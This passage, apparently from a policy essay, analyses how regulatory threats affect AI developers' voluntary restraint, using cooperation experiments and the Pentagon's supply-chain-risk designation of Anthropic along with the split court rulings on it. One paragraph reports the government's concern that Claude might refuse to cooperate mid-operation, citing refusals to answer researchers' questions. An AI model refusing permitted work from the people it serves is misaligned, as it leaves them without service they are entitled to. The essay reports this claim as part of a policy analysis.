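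It is harder to say how much talking contributed to cooperation. The villagers never had both the rule and the chance to talk, a combination Cardenas and colleagues suggested for future experiments, and the Cornell players could never talk without also facing a threat. Talking may therefore explain much of the near-perfect Cornell result. The Colombian rule was also already in force, so that experiment tests weak hierarchy directly and the shadow of hierarchy only indirectly. It doesn't show that the mere prospect of a rule weakens cooperation.

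AI developers have something in common with both groups. Anthropic limited access to its Mythos model in April 2026 before the government stepped in, so at least some developers show voluntary restraint that state pressure could weaken. California's penalty of up to $1 million per violation may be as weak a deterrent for a large developer as the fine was for the villagers. A company that used to ask whether a model was safe enough might start asking only whether it had followed its published framework. Nobody has shown that this has happened, and companies may have less public spirit to lose than villagers do. But Short and Toffel found that American factories, too, were less likely to follow through on promises to police themselves when they made those promises under explicit threats.

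### The Pentagon and Anthropic's limits

The Defense Department wanted "unfettered access to Claude across all lawful purposes". Anthropic insisted that the military not use its models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and talks collapsed in the winter, according to a CNBC account repeated in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

On 3 March 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. The government usually applies that label to companies with ties to foreign adversaries. The label lets the department keep Claude out of its contracts and make its contractors remove it from their work for the military. Anthropic sued in two courts, with different results.

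| | Title 10, section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct can create the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Ruling | 27 August, for Anthropic | 25 September, for the government, by two votes to one |
| Effect | A permanent injunction against the designation | The department can keep excluding Claude |

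In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy. She wrote that it had acted on "a desire to make a public example" of the company.

The appeals court majority in Washington concluded that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a specific contract term, and saw no connection with the company's public statements, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). The two courts applied different laws, so the appeals court did not have to reject Judge Lin's reading of the law in her case.

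The government argued that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation and that people could die as a result. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), its evidence was that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would violate its terms of use. The majority thought the concern reasonable and held that the law did not require the supplier to intend harm. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law did require intent.

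According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic has replied that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or a bad motive, and that he skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. The majority had treated the missing procedure as a harmless error. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that Anthropic had resolved the refusals the court cited, and that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after delivery.

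On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

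Two days after the government's filing, Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk. He described its limits as a ban on battlefield management and weapons development, which is much broader than Anthropic's own description, and asked who was in the department's supply chain "besides weapons developers".

The department has a reasonable point about who should decide. Elected officials, unlike a software supplier, answer to voters for how the military fights, and any customer may refuse to buy a product whose terms it dislikes. But the designation goes further than refusing to buy, because it also affects other companies that want to use Claude in their work for the department.

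Suppose a limit on military use costs a developer 10 in lost sales and is worth 15 to it in reputation and staff loyalty. The developer keeps the limit. If the government then adds a 50% chance of a penalty of 20 for keeping it, the expected cost rises to 20, and the developer is better off dropping the limit. A developer that never adopted a limit would not face the penalty, so the threat also discourages others from making specific promises.

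Anthropic had kept its limits as of November and went public that month at a value of almost $2 trillion, so a company of its size could evidently bear the penalty, though a smaller one might not. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* notes that the government could use the same power against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs. There is no clear evidence yet that other developers have loosened their limits because of the case.

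Federal departments pushed Anthropic in different directions. In June the Commerce Department forced the company to take two models offline because it considered them too easy to misuse, while the Defense Department was punishing the company for restricting how the military could use Claude. State pressure can therefore make a company's promises stricter or weaker, depending on which department has more power over it.

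### When companies can't tell what the government wants

The Cato Institute has complained that the White House accord of September 2026 doesn't make clear when and how the government may intervene. A company that signed can't easily tell whose judgement matters or what would satisfy them.

A vague threat has advantages for officials, though. They don't have to draft a rule in advance, and they don't look weak if they let a minor breach pass. They can also respond to a danger that nobody foresaw, which matters more for AI than for smoke or recycled plastic. A company that doesn't know exactly where the limit is may stay well clear of it. Lyon and Maxwell's simulations partly support this, because in some of them an industry made larger voluntary cuts when it was less sure how easily its opponents could campaign for a law.

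The threat of regulation can encourage restraint even when developers doubt the government will act, but it works less well when they don't know what the government wants. Suppose an unsafe release carries a 20% chance of a penalty of 100. A developer that knows which safeguards would satisfy officials will spend 15 on them to avoid an expected loss of 20. The government then rarely has to punish anyone, which keeps enforcement costs low. If the developer has only an even chance of guessing the right safeguards, spending 15 saves it an expected 10, so it will do nothing or spend the money on lobbying.

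Even a clear demand fails if the penalty is too unlikely. The Colombian villagers knew what the rule required but soon learned that the expected penalty for breaking it was small. Uncertainty about enforcement can therefore save the government money only while the expected penalty exceeds the cost of complying.

### Threats that help

A threat has to be credible to be useful, and at Cornell a missed target always brought a tax. A larger penalty also helped. Players gave up and made no cuts about 15 times per group under the mild threat, 5 times under the severe one, and slightly less often when the penalty grew with the size of the miss. A sliding penalty gives people a reason to make some cuts even if they expect others to fail. Legislators could copy this by making the rules stricter the further companies fall short of their pledge.

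The threat also has to target the harm. The Cornell tax depended only on how polluted the water was, so the players could avoid it only by polluting less. Anthropic could remove the grounds for its designation by dropping its limits, but that would not protect anyone from the uses those limits rule out. California's law is in between, since a developer can avoid its penalties either by becoming safer or by writing a vaguer framework.

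Finally, the law has to limit the threat, because a company has little reason to comply if officials can punish it anyway. Judge Lin's ruling enforced such a limit, while the Washington ruling gives the department much more discretion. The limits can also be too strict, as they may be in Anthropic's draft bill, under which a company might reasonably expect a judge to stop a model only very rarely.

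Even a well-designed threat may not be enough if the companies can't talk to each other. In an experiment at Cornell, five minutes of conversation was more effective than a harsher threat. The government could host such talks between AI developers and state which subjects competition law allows them to discuss.
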